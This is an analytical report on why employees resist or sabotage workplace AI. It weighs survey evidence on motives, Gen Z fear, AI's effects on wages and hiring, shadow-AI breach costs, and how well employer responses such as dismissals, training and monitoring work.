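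In theory, seniority alone could produce Writer's result. Half of the employees in its survey were managers. Suppose that all the Gen Z employees were non-managers, and that 44% of non-managers of every age admitted to sabotage, compared with 14% of managers. The overall figure would then be 29% and the Gen Z figure 44%, as Writer reported, even though age made no difference.

Some of the Gen Z employees were probably managers. If managers made up less than about a quarter of the Gen Z group, seniority could still explain the whole gap. Above that share, the Gen Z figure couldn't reach 44% without some effect of age or generation, even if no manager of any age had admitted to sabotage. Writer recorded both seniority and generation, so it could settle much of this by comparing Gen Z managers with older managers, and Gen Z non-managers with older non-managers.

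A larger survey would allow finer comparisons. *AI at Work* (2026), by the consulting firm BCG, surveyed 11,749 people and recorded their roles and ages. A survey of that size that asked about specific acts could show whether age still matters among people with the same role, department and access to approved tools. Following the same employees for several years would show whether their behavior changes after a promotion. Companies could also check their network logs, which record who opens an unapproved tool, even if that person wouldn't admit it, but not why they opened it.

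## Why employees resist

Most of the evidence about employees' motives is self-reported. Writer and Workplace Intelligence asked the employees who admitted to sabotage why they did it, and their answers don't point to one main cause.

### The reasons saboteurs gave

About 348 employees admitted to sabotage in the 2026 survey, and about 248 did in the 2025 survey. The Star reported the 2025 figures below.

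| Reason for sabotage | 2025 survey | 2026 survey | 2026, as a share of all 1,200 employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did not want AI to take their job | 28% | 30% | 9% |
| AI had too many security issues | 28% | 28% | 8% |
| AI diminished their value or creativity | 33% | 26% | 8% |
| Company executed its AI strategy badly | Not given | 26% | 8% |
| AI added to their workload | Not given | 20% | 6% |

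Fear for one's job came first in 2026, but 70% of the saboteurs didn't choose it, even though they could choose several reasons.

The order of the top four reasons means little because the gaps between them are small. Job fear leads security by 2 percentage points and the next two reasons by 4. Even in a random sample of 348 people, a gap would have to be nearly 7 points to be unlikely to arise by chance, assuming that people chose each reason independently. Only extra work is clearly less common than job fear.

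The change since 2025 isn't informative either. The share citing lost value or creativity, the most common reason in the first survey, fell from 33% to 26% in the second, but chance alone could produce a 7-point drop between groups this small, and the second survey added seven European countries. The Star's 28% figure for security also includes complaints about low-quality AI, and it's unclear whether Writer offered those as one answer or two.

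The headlines on Angelo's and Wilkins's articles attributed the sabotage to young people's fear, but neither article has a separate figure for Gen Z's reasons. Even if all of the roughly 104 saboteurs who cited job fear were Gen Z, they would be only about half of the Gen Z saboteurs, assuming the survey included close to 480 Gen Z employees.

It would also help to know how many of the other employees were afraid. In a February 2026 Gallup survey of 23,717 US workers, about 18% said AI or automation could eliminate their job within five years, as did 23% of those whose employer had adopted AI (Hoodline, 2026, relaying an Associated Press report). Angelo cites a KPMG finding that four in ten workers feared AI could take their job. People can have this fear without acting on it, so the 30% doesn't establish that the saboteurs were more afraid than their colleagues, though they may well be.

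Some of the reasons fit some acts much better than others. Worry about security is a sensible reason to refuse an AI tool but a strange reason to paste company data into a public chatbot, unless the employee thinks the company's own tool is even less safe. Writer's press release and article don't show which reasons went with which acts, so the 30% could include most of the deliberate saboteurs or very few of them.

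EMARKETER concludes from the survey that AI adoption is "a labor problem, not a tech issue", noting that 86% of employees said they had benefited from AI. That makes it unlikely that most of them had useless tools, but complaints about security and workload are at least partly about the technology. EMARKETER also reports that only 27% of employees thought they could be fired for refusing to use AI. Most apparently didn't know about that risk or didn't believe in it, so fear of being replaced by AI is different from fear of being punished for avoiding it.

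### Reasons in other surveys

Workers cite fear of being replaced more often when a question suggests it than when they are asked for their main reason for hesitating to use AI. In a June 2026 Software Finder survey of 1,005 US workers, 45% said that fear of becoming replaceable had made them less willing to use AI at work. But when Software Finder asked hesitant workers for their main barrier, 18% named concern about AI replacing their role, behind distrust of the tool's output (24%) and a preference for existing ways of working (19%).

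Only 15% of workers said they avoided new AI tools unless required to use them. Lichtenberg overstated the resistance by writing that half of these workers were actively resisting AI, since that half also includes reluctant workers and those who described themselves as "wait-and-see". Lichtenberg also overstated the role of fear by writing that 45% gave it as their reason for holding back, since the 45% is a share of all workers, including those who adopt new tools willingly.

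Software Finder's results support the idea that fear is more common among people with less secure positions. Among non-managers, 20% named replacement as their main reason for hesitating, compared with 12% of managers. Fear of becoming replaceable had affected 56% of Gen Z respondents and 42% of Gen X respondents. Only about 150 respondents were Gen Z, but a 14-point gap is larger than chance would usually produce in groups of this size.

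Workers who resisted AI earned about 20% less on average than those who embraced it, $65,645 compared with $81,526. This doesn't mean resistance lowered their pay. Managers, who presumably earned more, resisted less than other staff, and technology workers had the lowest rate of resistance among the larger industries.

Omni Calculator, a website of online calculators, got a different answer about motives. For Omni Calculator's *1 in 4 Workers Secretly Avoid AI at Work (2026 Survey)* (2026), it questioned 918 employed US adults, whom it recruited through Prolific in June. It asked what had made them avoid, delay or limit their use of AI:

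| Reason for avoiding or limiting AI | Share of workers |
|---|---|
| Pride in doing the work themselves | 39% |
| Distrust of its accuracy | 33% |
| Time spent fixing its output | 29% |
| Ethical concerns | 22% |
| Privacy concerns | 21% |
| Energy and water use | 21% |

Omni Calculator concludes that the reason employees resist is "rarely fear". The text of its article gives no figure for fear of losing a job, so this conclusion rests largely on a question about how people felt when expected to use AI. Only 6% said they mostly felt anxious, and 4% resentful. Someone could feel indifferent about using a chatbot now and still worry about losing their job in a few years.

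When saboteurs in Writer's survey said that AI diminished their value or creativity, they may have meant something close to pride. When Fortune asked WalkMe co-founder Dan Adika about workers who don't use the AI they have, he said, "They have pride in what they do." In Omni Calculator's survey, workers explained in their own words why they had last skipped AI. Most often, they wanted to keep a personal voice, especially in sensitive messages. Others thought the task was too simple to be worth writing a prompt and checking the result.

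Senior leaders were the most likely to cite pride (53%). They were also the most likely to have secretly avoided AI at least once, at 40% compared with 19% of employees who managed nobody. They used AI the most, which gave them more occasions to avoid it. Still, fear of replacement probably doesn't explain most secret avoidance if senior leaders are about twice as likely to do it.

These surveys mostly cover avoidance, which is milder than sabotage. In Omni Calculator's survey, 5% admitted to claiming that a tool "didn't work" to avoid using it, which was the behaviour closest to deliberate sabotage. Another 14% had talked other people out of using AI.

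Pretending to use AI probably has a separate cause. Employees who fake enthusiasm are presumably afraid of looking out of date, and they could have that fear even if nobody expected AI to take any jobs. In Software Finder's survey, 13% of workers had pretended to use AI, including 18% of Gen Z, and 39% had felt pressure to appear engaged with a tool they rarely used. Omni Calculator's figure for pretending was 10% when it asked about this directly, but 4% when it listed the behaviour among several others. Fortune (2026) reports that 28.3% of 2,037 US workers in another WalkMe survey had pretended in a meeting to know more about AI than they did, down from 45.2% a year earlier.

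### Whether the fear is well founded

In July 2026 the investment firm Apollo Global Management published *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a study of 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025 that found evidence that AI was holding down pay. Lichtenberg suggested that this effect on pay could explain the sabotage, since workers "seem to know that these machines will make them poorer".

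Edlich and Slok measured exposure with the Anthropic Economic Index. It uses records of conversations with Claude to estimate how much of an occupation's work people do with AI, giving more weight to important tasks. They counted an occupation as highly exposed if it scored at least 0.5, which means people had used Claude for at least half of its weighted tasks. Only 11 occupations qualified, including computer programmers, customer service representatives, financial analysts and market researchers. Several of the 11 match departments in Writer's survey.

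They then compared the change in real wages (wages adjusted for inflation) in those 11 occupations with the change in the others, using this equation:

log(*wage*ᵢₜ) = α + β(*Post*ₜ × *Exposed*ᵢ) + γᵢ + δₜ + εᵢₜ

*i* is the occupation and *t* the year. *Post* is 1 from 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release, and 0 before. *Exposed* is 1 for the 11 exposed occupations. The γ term removes permanent differences between occupations, δ removes changes that affected every occupation in a given year, and ε is the unexplained remainder. β is the extra change in exposed occupations after 2022. Economists call this a difference-in-differences design. It works only if wages in the two groups would otherwise have moved in parallel.

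The estimate of β for wages was −0.0667, which Edlich and Slok describe as real wage growth 6.7 percentage points slower in exposed occupations. Because the equation uses the level of wages, this is the total shortfall for the period, not a yearly one. Real wages in exposed occupations from 2023 to 2025 averaged about 6.5% less than if they had kept pace with those in other occupations. Edlich and Slok estimate the loss at $28 billion a year for 5.8 million workers, or about $4,800 each.

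The study found no statistically significant effect on employment, but its estimate was too imprecise to rule out substantial job losses in these occupations. The estimate is compatible with anything from a fall of about 21% to a rise of about 11%.

The wage result is also fragile. The effect shrank from 6.7% to 1.9% when Edlich and Slok lowered the threshold for high exposure to 0.4, and to 1.7%, which was no longer significant, when they raised it to 0.6. The strictest definition therefore gave the smallest effect, although they interpret the results as a sign that stricter definitions pick out harder-hit occupations. Raising the threshold to 0.6 drops only four of the 11 occupations, so most of the main result seems to depend on those four.

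Losses were largest in the lowest-paid quarter of occupations, at 10.7%, while the highest-paid quarter had no significant loss. For management and professional occupations, which probably include many of Writer's respondents, the estimate was about 4% and only weakly significant. These breakdowns may be unreliable, because Edlich and Slok report an estimate for blue-collar work even though none of the 11 exposed occupations is blue-collar, and they don't explain how they calculated it.

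Edlich and Slok acknowledge that their exposure measure covers only Anthropic's tools, that they could match only 321 of roughly 800 occupations, and that the labour market's recovery from the pandemic may have affected the results. Lichtenberg also cites a literature review that found little evidence of economy-wide job loss or wage decline in most datasets. Esther Smith (2026) contrasts Apollo's finding with the accounting firm PwC's finding that employers pay 62% more for roles where they explicitly ask for AI skills.

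Even if Apollo is right about wages, the link to sabotage is speculative. Writer finished its survey six months before the study came out, and pay is not among the published reasons for sabotage. Employees may notice that their own pay has stalled, but they can't easily see that it has grown more slowly than pay in other occupations, or that AI is the cause.

Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, wrote in July that unemployment had not risen more among workers whose tasks people often automate with Claude than among less exposed workers (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar bloodbath*). He argued that people still have to direct AI and catch its errors, and that Claude does not handle all the tasks of any occupation. He didn't expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably within a year. Anthropic sells the technology, but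 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has repeatedly predicted severe job losses, so McCrory was not repeating the company's position. His finding is compatible with Apollo's, since pay can fall behind without anyone losing a job.

McCrory did accept that hiring of young people had weakened in exposed occupations. In August, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) published the best evidence on this, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, which uses records from the payroll company ADP. They found no widespread job displacement, but between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the most exposed occupations and grew by about 10% in the others. Young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others, compared with 15% lower a year earlier. Experienced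 workers had no comparable gap.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the adjustment so far was mainly in employment rather than base pay, almost the opposite of Apollo's result. The loss of junior staff doesn't explain the conflict, because employing fewer young people, who usually earn less, should raise the average wage in an occupation. Differences in the data might explain it, since the ADP figure excludes bonuses and the two studies measure exposure differently.

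Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. It shrinks when they account for education, and some of the trends began before generative AI was in wide use. It also comes mostly from employers hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing them. Everyone in Writer's survey already had a job, so the evidence supports a young employee's fear of struggling to find another job better than a fear of losing the present one. The two fears are connected, because losing a job is worse when the market for junior staff is weak.

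Announced layoffs are the most visible evidence, and probably what most employees hear about. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counts the job cuts that US employers announce and records the reasons they give. The totals below come from Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*. The AI figures come from the firm's *Challenger Report* (2025) and CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026).

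| January to November | All announced US job cuts | Cuts attributed to AI | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 1,170,821 | 54,694 | 5% |
| 2026 | 692,510 | 142,393 | 21% |

Employers blamed AI for 160% more cuts than in the same months of 2025, while total cuts fell by 41%. The monthly figures vary widely. CME Group (2026) gives 38,579 AI-related cuts for May. November had 20,992, which CFi.CN reports was more than 16 times October's number, so October had at most about 1,300. A few large announcements evidently change the monthly figures a lot.

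Consumer-products makers and insurers also cited AI in November's layoff announcements, "not just technology companies", Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer, said in Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026). Most of the employees Writer surveyed work outside the technology industry, and they may have more reason to worry now than when they answered.

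However, Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) points out that these counts reflect the reasons employers give and don't measure what caused each cut. A company with falling sales may prefer to tell investors that it is automating. Elena Magrini, an economist at the labour-market analytics firm Lightcast, told Human Resources Director that the data did not show AI replacing workers in large numbers. Some plans also stretch over years, such as Procter & Gamble's plan to cut its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030.

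The cuts attributed to AI so far this year amount to fewer than one in a thousand US workers. EMARKETER considers employees' fear justified because 69% of executives in Writer's survey reported AI-related layoffs, but each company could be dismissing only a few people. For most office workers, the risk of losing their job to AI has therefore been small so far. But their fear is mostly about the next few years, and last year's payroll records can't show it is mistaken, particularly while AI is improving this quickly.

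### Withholding knowledge and effort

An employee who expects AI to take over their job can avoid teaching it, which is subtler than anything on Writer's list. *Expertise capture in workplace AI*, published in November 2026, explains that when a worker corrects an AI assistant or gives it a good example, the employer may be able to log that input and use it to improve a tool that everyone shares. The paper cites earlier research in which people withheld knowledge once they expected others to use it against them, and more recent work that links this habit to insecurity about AI.

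It also describes an assistant rolled out to more than 5,000 customer-support workers, which had learned from the conversations of the most successful ones and passed on their ways of handling customers to the rest. That is good for the company and for new staff, but the skilled workers lose some of their advantage. They also can't easily withhold their expertise, because if they use the assistant to do their job, they may have to give it up and work more slowly.

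The economic theory of this is more developed than the evidence. *Artificial Intelligence in Team Dynamics* (2025) presents a mathematical model in which an employer can replace one member of a team with AI. Workers would rather avoid effort, and each decides whether to make an effort after getting a signal about whether the previous worker did. One worker's effort is worth more when colleagues also make an effort. The AI always makes an effort and is as effective as a person, yet the employer may still do best by leaving some of its AI capacity unused. In the model, replacing people can hurt the employer by changing the incentives of the rest of the team, but the paper contains no observations of real workers.

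*Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) reports a field experiment that comes closer to actual behaviour, although it concerns reputation more than replacement. Workers on an online platform did a job that could lead to a contract extension. The experimenter asked the treatment groups whether they wanted their feedback to include information about their reliance on AI. About 30% asked to have it removed, and the experimenter left it out. Many workers saw a record of their AI use as harmful even though the job allowed it.

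This makes it plausible that people hide how they work with AI when their income is at stake. It doesn't show that they would put in less effort or spoil the results. To test that, researchers would need to tell some workers, truthfully, that the employer might use their output to automate the job, tell others that it would not, and compare the quality of their work.

### Fear compared with poor tools

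Concerns about the quality of the tools are more prominent in surveys of ordinary workers than in headlines about Writer's survey. Distrust of the output ranked above fear of replacement in Software Finder's survey, and inaccuracy and time spent on corrections ranked high in Omni Calculator's. Hesitant workers in Software Finder's survey were most likely to say that clearer evidence of benefits (21%) or greater trust in the output (20%) would change their minds.

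The saboteurs in Writer's survey are a minority with stronger feelings, and their reasons may differ from those of people who merely hesitate. Between 30% and 56% of the saboteurs chose at least one reason concerning their own position (job fear, or lost value or creativity). Between 28% and 74% chose at least one concerning the tools or the way the company introduced them (security, strategy or workload). The ranges are wide because Writer's published results don't show how far the answers overlap, so it's unclear which kind of reason is more common.

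Fear and distrust may also reinforce each other. Gen Z was the generation most affected by fear in Software Finder's survey. It was also the most distrustful of AI's accuracy in Omni Calculator's survey, at 48% compared with 29% of Gen X. Someone who fears being replaced has a motive to notice AI's mistakes, and complaining about security is more respectable than admitting to fear. But someone who sees an employer replacing staff with an unreliable tool could reasonably be both afraid and critical.

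If poor tools cause the resistance, it should fade as AI improves, but if fear of losing jobs causes it, it should grow, since better tools can do more of the work. AI improved a great deal between Writer's surveys, yet admitted sabotage hardly changed, and neither did the share of saboteurs who cited fear for their jobs. The two effects could have cancelled out, but the surveys covered different countries, and companies don't always give their staff the latest tools.

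Writer could learn more from its existing answers by comparing the reasons employees gave with what they did. If those who cited job fear mostly refused AI or falsified metrics, while those who complained about the tools mostly used other ones, each explanation would fit a different group. Writer could also ask employees who hadn't sabotaged anything about their fears and their tools. If they were just as afraid as the saboteurs but had better tools, fear would be a poor explanation of who resists.

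A company could run the most convincing test of why employees resist AI by randomly assigning teams to four groups. One group would get better AI tools, another a promise that they would not lose their jobs to AI for two years, a third both, and a fourth neither. The company would then compare how often each group refused to use AI, used unapproved tools or handed in work that the AI had spoiled. Employees would have to believe the promise, which may be the hardest part to arrange.

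## What resistance costs companies and what their responses achieve

### What executives fear and what companies have measured

In Writer's survey, 76% of executives called sabotage a serious threat to their company, a forecast that nobody can check yet. The survey also found that 67% believed an unapproved AI tool had already caused a leak or breach at their company. That belief is about a past event, but many of them may have had no good way of knowing whether it happened. Emerging Europe's *Policy without control* reports that only 29% of the organisations in a large study of data breaches ran regular audits for unapproved AI.

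The study is the 2026 edition of IBM's annual report on the cost of data breaches. The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, gathered data on 602 organisations that suffered a breach between March 2025 and February 2026, a period that includes Writer's fieldwork. IBM (2026) put the average cost of a breach at $4.99 million. According to *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report*, a summary by the law firm Baker Donelson, the share of incidents involving shadow AI rose from 20% to 43% in a year, and the average cost of these incidents rose from $4.63 million to $5.39 million.

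A breach involving shadow AI therefore cost about $400,000 (8%) more than the average breach. Much of the increase in the cost of shadow AI breaches since 2025 had little to do with shadow AI, because the average breach of any kind became 12% more expensive. That rate alone would have raised the cost of a shadow AI breach to about $5.19 million. IBM's *2025 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2025) gave a larger extra cost, $670,000, but that was for organisations with a high level of shadow AI, so the two amounts aren't comparable.

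Sources differ on what the 43% is a share of. Cybersecurity Dive describes it as a share of security incidents, while *AI Governance Gaps Drive Record Breach Costs*, an article by the security vendor Kiteworks, describes it as a share of breached organisations. Either way, it leaves out companies that had no breach.

About half of the shadow AI incidents (49%) led to the loss or compromise of data. That is roughly 21% of a group in which every organisation had suffered a breach. If Kiteworks is right, this casts doubt on Writer's survey, in which two thirds of executives at ordinary companies believed that an unapproved tool had caused a leak or breach at theirs. Some may have been thinking of small leaks that no breach study would pick up, such as a salesperson pasting a price list into ChatGPT. Others may have assumed there was a leak because they knew how their staff worked.

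The IBM figures also have serious limits, which Emerging Europe sets out. The sample isn't random and probably favours organisations with mature security programmes. Ponemon estimated the costs instead of taking them from financial records, and it drew a new sample each year, so part of the rise from 20% to 43% may come from studying different organisations. IBM also sells security products. A company with a lot of shadow AI may have generally disorderly systems, which would make any breach more expensive.

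A simpler reason for the rise is that people now use AI much more. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) reports that the share of employees who frequently use AI tools rose from 15% to 45% in a year. Verizon's summary calls this shadow AI, but the 45% covers all regular users of AI on company devices, "authorized or not", according to the full report as quoted in National Law Review's *Shadow AI Continues to Expose Company IP* (2026). The full report also states that 67% of users reached AI services on those devices through non-corporate accounts.

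Verizon ranks shadow AI as the third most common *non-malicious* activity related to data leaks, so the best available figures on "sabotage" mostly measure damage from carelessness.

The closest figures for malicious acts come from another Ponemon study, which the security company DTEX published in February. It covered 354 organisations that had each experienced at least one serious incident caused by an insider. Help Net Security's *The $19.5 million insider risk problem* breaks down the figures.

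| Type of insider incident | Average yearly cost per organisation |
|---|---|
| Negligence or mistakes | $10.3 million |
| Malicious insiders | $4.7 million |
| Credential theft | $4.5 million |

The $4.7 million covers sabotage of every kind, along with data theft, fraud and unauthorised disclosure, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cost of Insider Incidents Surges 20% to Nearly $20m*. Sabotage of AI projects must be only part of that, presumably a small part. The article also blames the negligence on shadow AI, but DTEX's *Insider Risk Costs Hit $19.5M USD Per Year* (2026) doesn't give a separate cost for shadow AI. It reports only that 73% of organisations worry that unauthorised AI use creates hidden routes for data to leave.

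Security studies would miss some deliberate sabotage. If an employee falsifies the figures on an AI tool, the company may cancel a good product or keep paying for the old way of working, and nobody records an incident. The 76% of executives may have had this kind of damage in mind. There are no comparable cost figures for it, so their fear is unsupported but could still be justified.

### Sabotage and weak returns

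Only 29% of the executives in Writer's survey reported a significant return from generative AI, and 48% called AI adoption at their company a massive disappointment. Writer doesn't quite blame saboteurs for this. Its article on the results lists four things that companies with good returns have in common, and a low rate of sabotage isn't one of them. These companies tie AI to revenue, let business teams work independently while IT keeps oversight, set rules before expanding, and treat AI as a reorganisation of the company.

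Writer says it built its platform around these requirements, and cites a study by the research firm Forrester in which companies using the platform earned an average return of 333%. The list may still be right, but Writer's article doesn't show how often companies with poor returns did the same four things.

A survey from the same winter, *Botsitting, botshitting, and the hidden human labor of AI at work* (Hinds, Hoffman and colleagues, 2026), offers a different explanation. It covered 6,000 full-time workers in the US, the UK and Australia who do most of their work on a computer. Three quarters said AI made them more productive, and on average they thought automation saved them about 11 hours a week, but only 13% said their organisation was performing significantly better because of AI.

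Hinds and colleagues argue that much of the time saved goes into "botsitting", their word for giving AI background information, checking its answers and fixing its mistakes. Workers spent an average of 6.4 hours a week on this, and said 36% of their AI sessions failed so badly that they had to start again or substantially redo the work. If the 11 hours saved don't already account for botsitting, the net saving is 4.6 hours.

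These are workers' own estimates, and the survey comes from an institute owned by Glean, which sells an AI platform. Still, the survey describes weak returns that can be explained without sabotage.

Writer's figures allow a rough estimate of the time lost when employees refuse to use AI. Super-users said they saved about seven hours a week more than slow adopters. In Writer's 2025 report, at most about one in ten employees refused to use AI tools or their output. If each of them lost seven hours a week, the average across all employees would be 0.7 hours, about a ninth of the time that workers in the Glean survey spent botsitting. The estimate combines different surveys and relies on self-reported hours, but the gap is wide enough that it would remain even if the figures were off by a good deal.

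Twelve per cent of workers in the Glean survey admitted to handing in AI output that they believed was wrong, which Writer's critics and supporters might both call sabotage. This is close to Wilkins's description of employees who leave poor AI work unfixed, and it does the employer the same damage whatever the motive. Hinds and colleagues attribute such behaviour to cutting corners, which they say happens when employers neither track nor reward checking AI output. A company looking for opponents of its AI strategy would probably overlook these workers, because heavy users of AI were more likely to cut corners than light users.

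Other acts on Writer's list may even improve returns. Among workers who reported gains in both productivity and quality from AI, 54% used unapproved tools or used approved ones in ways that broke the rules. Hinds and colleagues say these workers were more likely than others to bend or break rules. In Gartner's (2026) survey of 12,004 employees and managers in 40 countries, people who combined personal AI tools with their company's were 1.7 times as likely to report saving significant time as those who used only the company's. Gartner warns, however, that using personal tools may put data at greater risk.

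Poor tools could also cause both resistance and weak returns. In the Glean survey, 53% of workers said their AI systems couldn't access information critical to their job. If a company buys an assistant that can't read the documents its staff need, some employees might stop using it and others might switch to ChatGPT. Returns would also be low because the assistant is poor. A researcher comparing this company with a better-equipped one would find more sabotage where returns were lower, even if the sabotage hadn't reduced them. Disappointing returns could also cause resistance if executives respond by pressing staff harder.

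Microsoft's *Agents, human agency, and the opportunity for every organization* (2026) attributes most of AI's reported impact to organisations. In its survey of 20,000 AI-using knowledge workers in 10 countries, organisational factors such as culture, support from managers and how companies develop staff accounted for 67% of that impact, and individual mindset and behaviour for 32%.

The split is less exact than it sounds. Respondents rated both their employer's culture and AI's effect on their own work, including its effect on their career prospects and how likely they were to stay at the company. Someone who is happy at work will probably rate all of these highly. The 67% presumably measures how closely the answers are related, not how much a company would gain by changing its culture.

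Microsoft also sorted the respondents by their own skill with AI and by how ready their organisation was to use it. Ten per cent were skilled people in unready organisations, and only 5% were people in ready organisations whose own skills lagged. That second group is the nearest match to the workforce Eric Vaughan describes at IgniteTech. However, Microsoft surveyed only people who use AI, which would have excluded the employees Vaughan complains about most.

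### Threats and dismissals

In Writer's survey, 60% of executives planned to lay off employees who can't or won't use AI, and 77% would deny promotion to those who refuse to become proficient. But only 27% of employees thought that refusing could get them fired. Executives may not have told their staff, in which case the threat won't change behaviour, or they may have been less serious than their answers suggest. The employees also all used AI already, so many may never have had reason to consider the risk.

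Executives can also more easily report a plan to dismiss people in a survey than carry it out. Writer's press release and article include no figure for executives who have already dismissed someone for not using AI.

IgniteTech did carry it out, replacing nearly 80% of its staff between early 2023 and the first quarter of 2024. *Fortune* reviewed headcount figures that support the percentage, but the reasons come from Vaughan. Lichtenberg doesn't say how many people refused to use AI, describe any particular act of sabotage or quote any former employees, who might give a different account.

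The training before the dismissals may have lasted a quarter rather than a year. Stoller writes that employees resisted despite a year of training, but also quotes Vaughan saying that it took one day a week "for an entire quarter". One day a week matches the 20% of payroll Vaughan mentions, but over a single quarter it would be about 5% of a year's payroll. That is still generous by most companies' standards, though three months isn't long for an engineer to change their mind about a technology that often made mistakes.

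Vaughan says IgniteTech ended 2024 with Ebitda (profit before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation) of nearly 75%, presumably as a share of revenue, which he puts in nine figures. He also reports that the company had launched two AI products and completed the purchase of another software company, Khoros. By his account, it could build a customer-ready product in as little as four days and was adding staff by early 2026.

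These results have no point of comparison. Lichtenberg gives no profit figure for the years before the replacements, so the margin could already have been high. IgniteTech also hired a chief AI officer and made every division report to the AI organisation, and AI models improved greatly over the same period. A company that kept its staff and gave them better tools a year later might have won over some of the same sceptics.

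Joshua Wöhle of Mindstone described a client that took a similar approach, ordering staff to spend every Friday on AI retraining. If employees didn't report back on their work, the client invited them to leave. In Lichtenberg's article, Wöhle didn't name the company or say how the policy turned out.

Wöhle contrasts Ikea with the payments company Klarna to argue for retraining. Klarna drew attention for cutting customer-support staff in favour of AI and then rehiring, but it disputes that account and says it laid off no employees. It says AI reduced the work of outside contractors from the equivalent of about 3,000 full-time agents to 2,200, and that a contractor rehired two people for a pilot. Ikea says it automates tasks rather than jobs, but Lichtenberg gives no results for its approach. In his account, neither company was dealing with employees who refused to use AI, so we can learn little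 from the contrast about how to handle resistance.

Sue Duris argues that threats make resistance worse by confirming the fear behind it. For this to be true, threats must make employees more afraid, and frightened employees must resist more. Gartner offers some support for the second claim, reporting that anxiety about losing jobs to AI is slowing adoption and that employees with a positive outlook on AI are 3.4 times as likely to be highly productive. But the productivity may have come first, since people who get good results from AI would feel more positive about it.

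Duris also cites research by the staffing company ManpowerGroup in which AI use at work rose by 13% in a year while employees' confidence in it fell by 18%. If those figures are right, companies can get employees to use AI more even as they trust it less, at least for a while. Executives who only want adoption would count that as success, but it would be a warning to those who want employees to say when the AI is wrong.

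Duris's loop probably explains little of the 29% so far, because most employees in Writer's survey didn't think they could be fired for refusing. It may work better as a prediction. If many of the 60% carry out their plans, their remaining employees will hear about it, and how they respond will properly test the loop.

### Counting AI use

The easiest way for an employer to identify non-users to dismiss is to count how often people use the tools. Gartner warns that most leaders mistake figures on access and adoption for real change. In its survey, 19% of employees said AI saved them no time, though some of them could still meet a usage target.

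The Glean survey suggests that "careless practices" might also rise with usage. In the table, these include handing in AI work that the employee can't explain, breaking the rules on AI tools, and blaming AI for one's own mistakes.

| Share of work time involving AI | Frequently do botsitting | Admit at least one careless practice |
|---|---|---|
| 1–19% | 35% | 50% |
| 20–49% | 65% | 73% |
| 50% or more | 74% | 82% |

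Heavy users have more chances to be careless, and many of them probably chose to use AI that much, so the table doesn't prove that pushing light users to use more AI would make them careless. But an employer who sets a usage target without giving people time to check the output is taking that risk.

Companies that measure how much employees use AI can also penalise good judgement. Hinds and colleagues found that the workers who gained most from AI were 18% more likely than those who gained least to deliberately avoid it for certain tasks. In Microsoft's survey, 43% of the most advanced users intentionally did some work without AI to keep their skills sharp, compared with 30% of other users. The advanced users were also more likely to pause before a task to decide whether a person or AI should do it (53% compared with 33%). A manager who ranked staff by hours of AI use could mark these people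 down, and Writer might count them as saboteurs if they declined a tool their employer had told them to use.

Some employees would respond to a usage target by pretending to use AI. Some workers in Software Finder's survey did pretend, as one would expect where managers count logins, but people who only want to look up to date would do the same. If pretending became common, an employer could meet its target, see no improvement in the work and blame the AI.

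### Involvement, training and better tools

Writer, Gartner and most consultants recommend persuasion over threats, but much of their evidence comes from one-off surveys. Microsoft, for example, reports from a July 2025 survey of 1,800 people that when managers visibly used AI, employees reported a "17-point lift" in the value they got from AI agents and a 30-point lift in their trust in those agents. "Lift" suggests that the managers caused the difference, but the figures could equally mean that teams already doing well with AI had managers who used it.

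Bosses also made up most of the 1,800 respondents, with 819 senior leaders and 520 managers. Only 461 people, about a quarter, managed nobody. Leaders tend to be more enthusiastic about AI than their staff, so the result may not hold for the junior employees whom companies most want to persuade.

The evidence on training is mixed. Gartner says that standard software training doesn't improve how employees feel about AI or build trust. It found that positive adoption depended most on employees' confidence in their present and future roles and on continuing, open communication about what AI will mean for jobs. But Protiviti's research found much higher AI use among employees with training. Both could be right if training teaches people to use a tool without changing how they feel about it. Vaughan reached roughly that conclusion at IgniteTech and replaced employees.

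Training may prevent careless leaks better than deliberate sabotage, because people who don't know the rules can learn them. Yet in IBM's study, the share of breached organisations that trained employees on AI risks fell from 36% to 30% in a year, and the share with strict approval processes for AI fell from 45% to 38%. Only 32% had a finished policy on AI. IBM sampled different organisations each year, so the declines may not be real. The low figures are still surprising, given how many executives say they fear what their employees will do with AI.

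Duris's main recommendation is to involve employees in designing AI systems. She points out that nearly all the actual and potential AI champions in Writer's survey had either helped to build AI tools for their company or would like to. That figure combines people who took part with people who only wanted to, so it can't show what taking part achieves. Comparing sabotage between the two groups would be much more useful. For now, the case for involving employees is mainly that the idea is plausible and that they often know things about the work that a project needs.

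Supplying an AI tool is clearly not enough to prevent shadow AI, though better tools ought to reduce it. Gartner found that 88% of employees with access to their company's AI also used personal AI tools for work, often to save time. It advises companies to improve the experience of using their own tools. An employer would have to match the tools its staff can get themselves, which is difficult when AI developers release better models every few months.

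Giving the approved tools access to the right information may also help. Hinds and colleagues found that workers were 52% less likely to hand in work they couldn't explain if their organisation's AI had good access to the context of their work. They say their main findings hold after adjusting for role, industry, organisation size and how much people use AI. That is more careful than most research by vendors, but workers rated both their employer's systems and their own conduct, and they did so only once. The institute plans to study these patterns over time.

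Companies can also look for unapproved tools directly. Emerging Europe recommends monitoring network traffic, checking login records and searching expense claims for AI subscriptions, because a written policy won't reveal who is pasting customer records into a chatbot. DTEX, which sells software for this kind of monitoring, reports that programmes against insider risk prevented an average of seven incidents and saved $8.2 million a year per organisation. These figures are estimates, because prevented incidents can't be observed. Monitoring also identifies employees who use unapproved tools because they are enthusiastic about AI, and how a company responds matters more than finding the tools.

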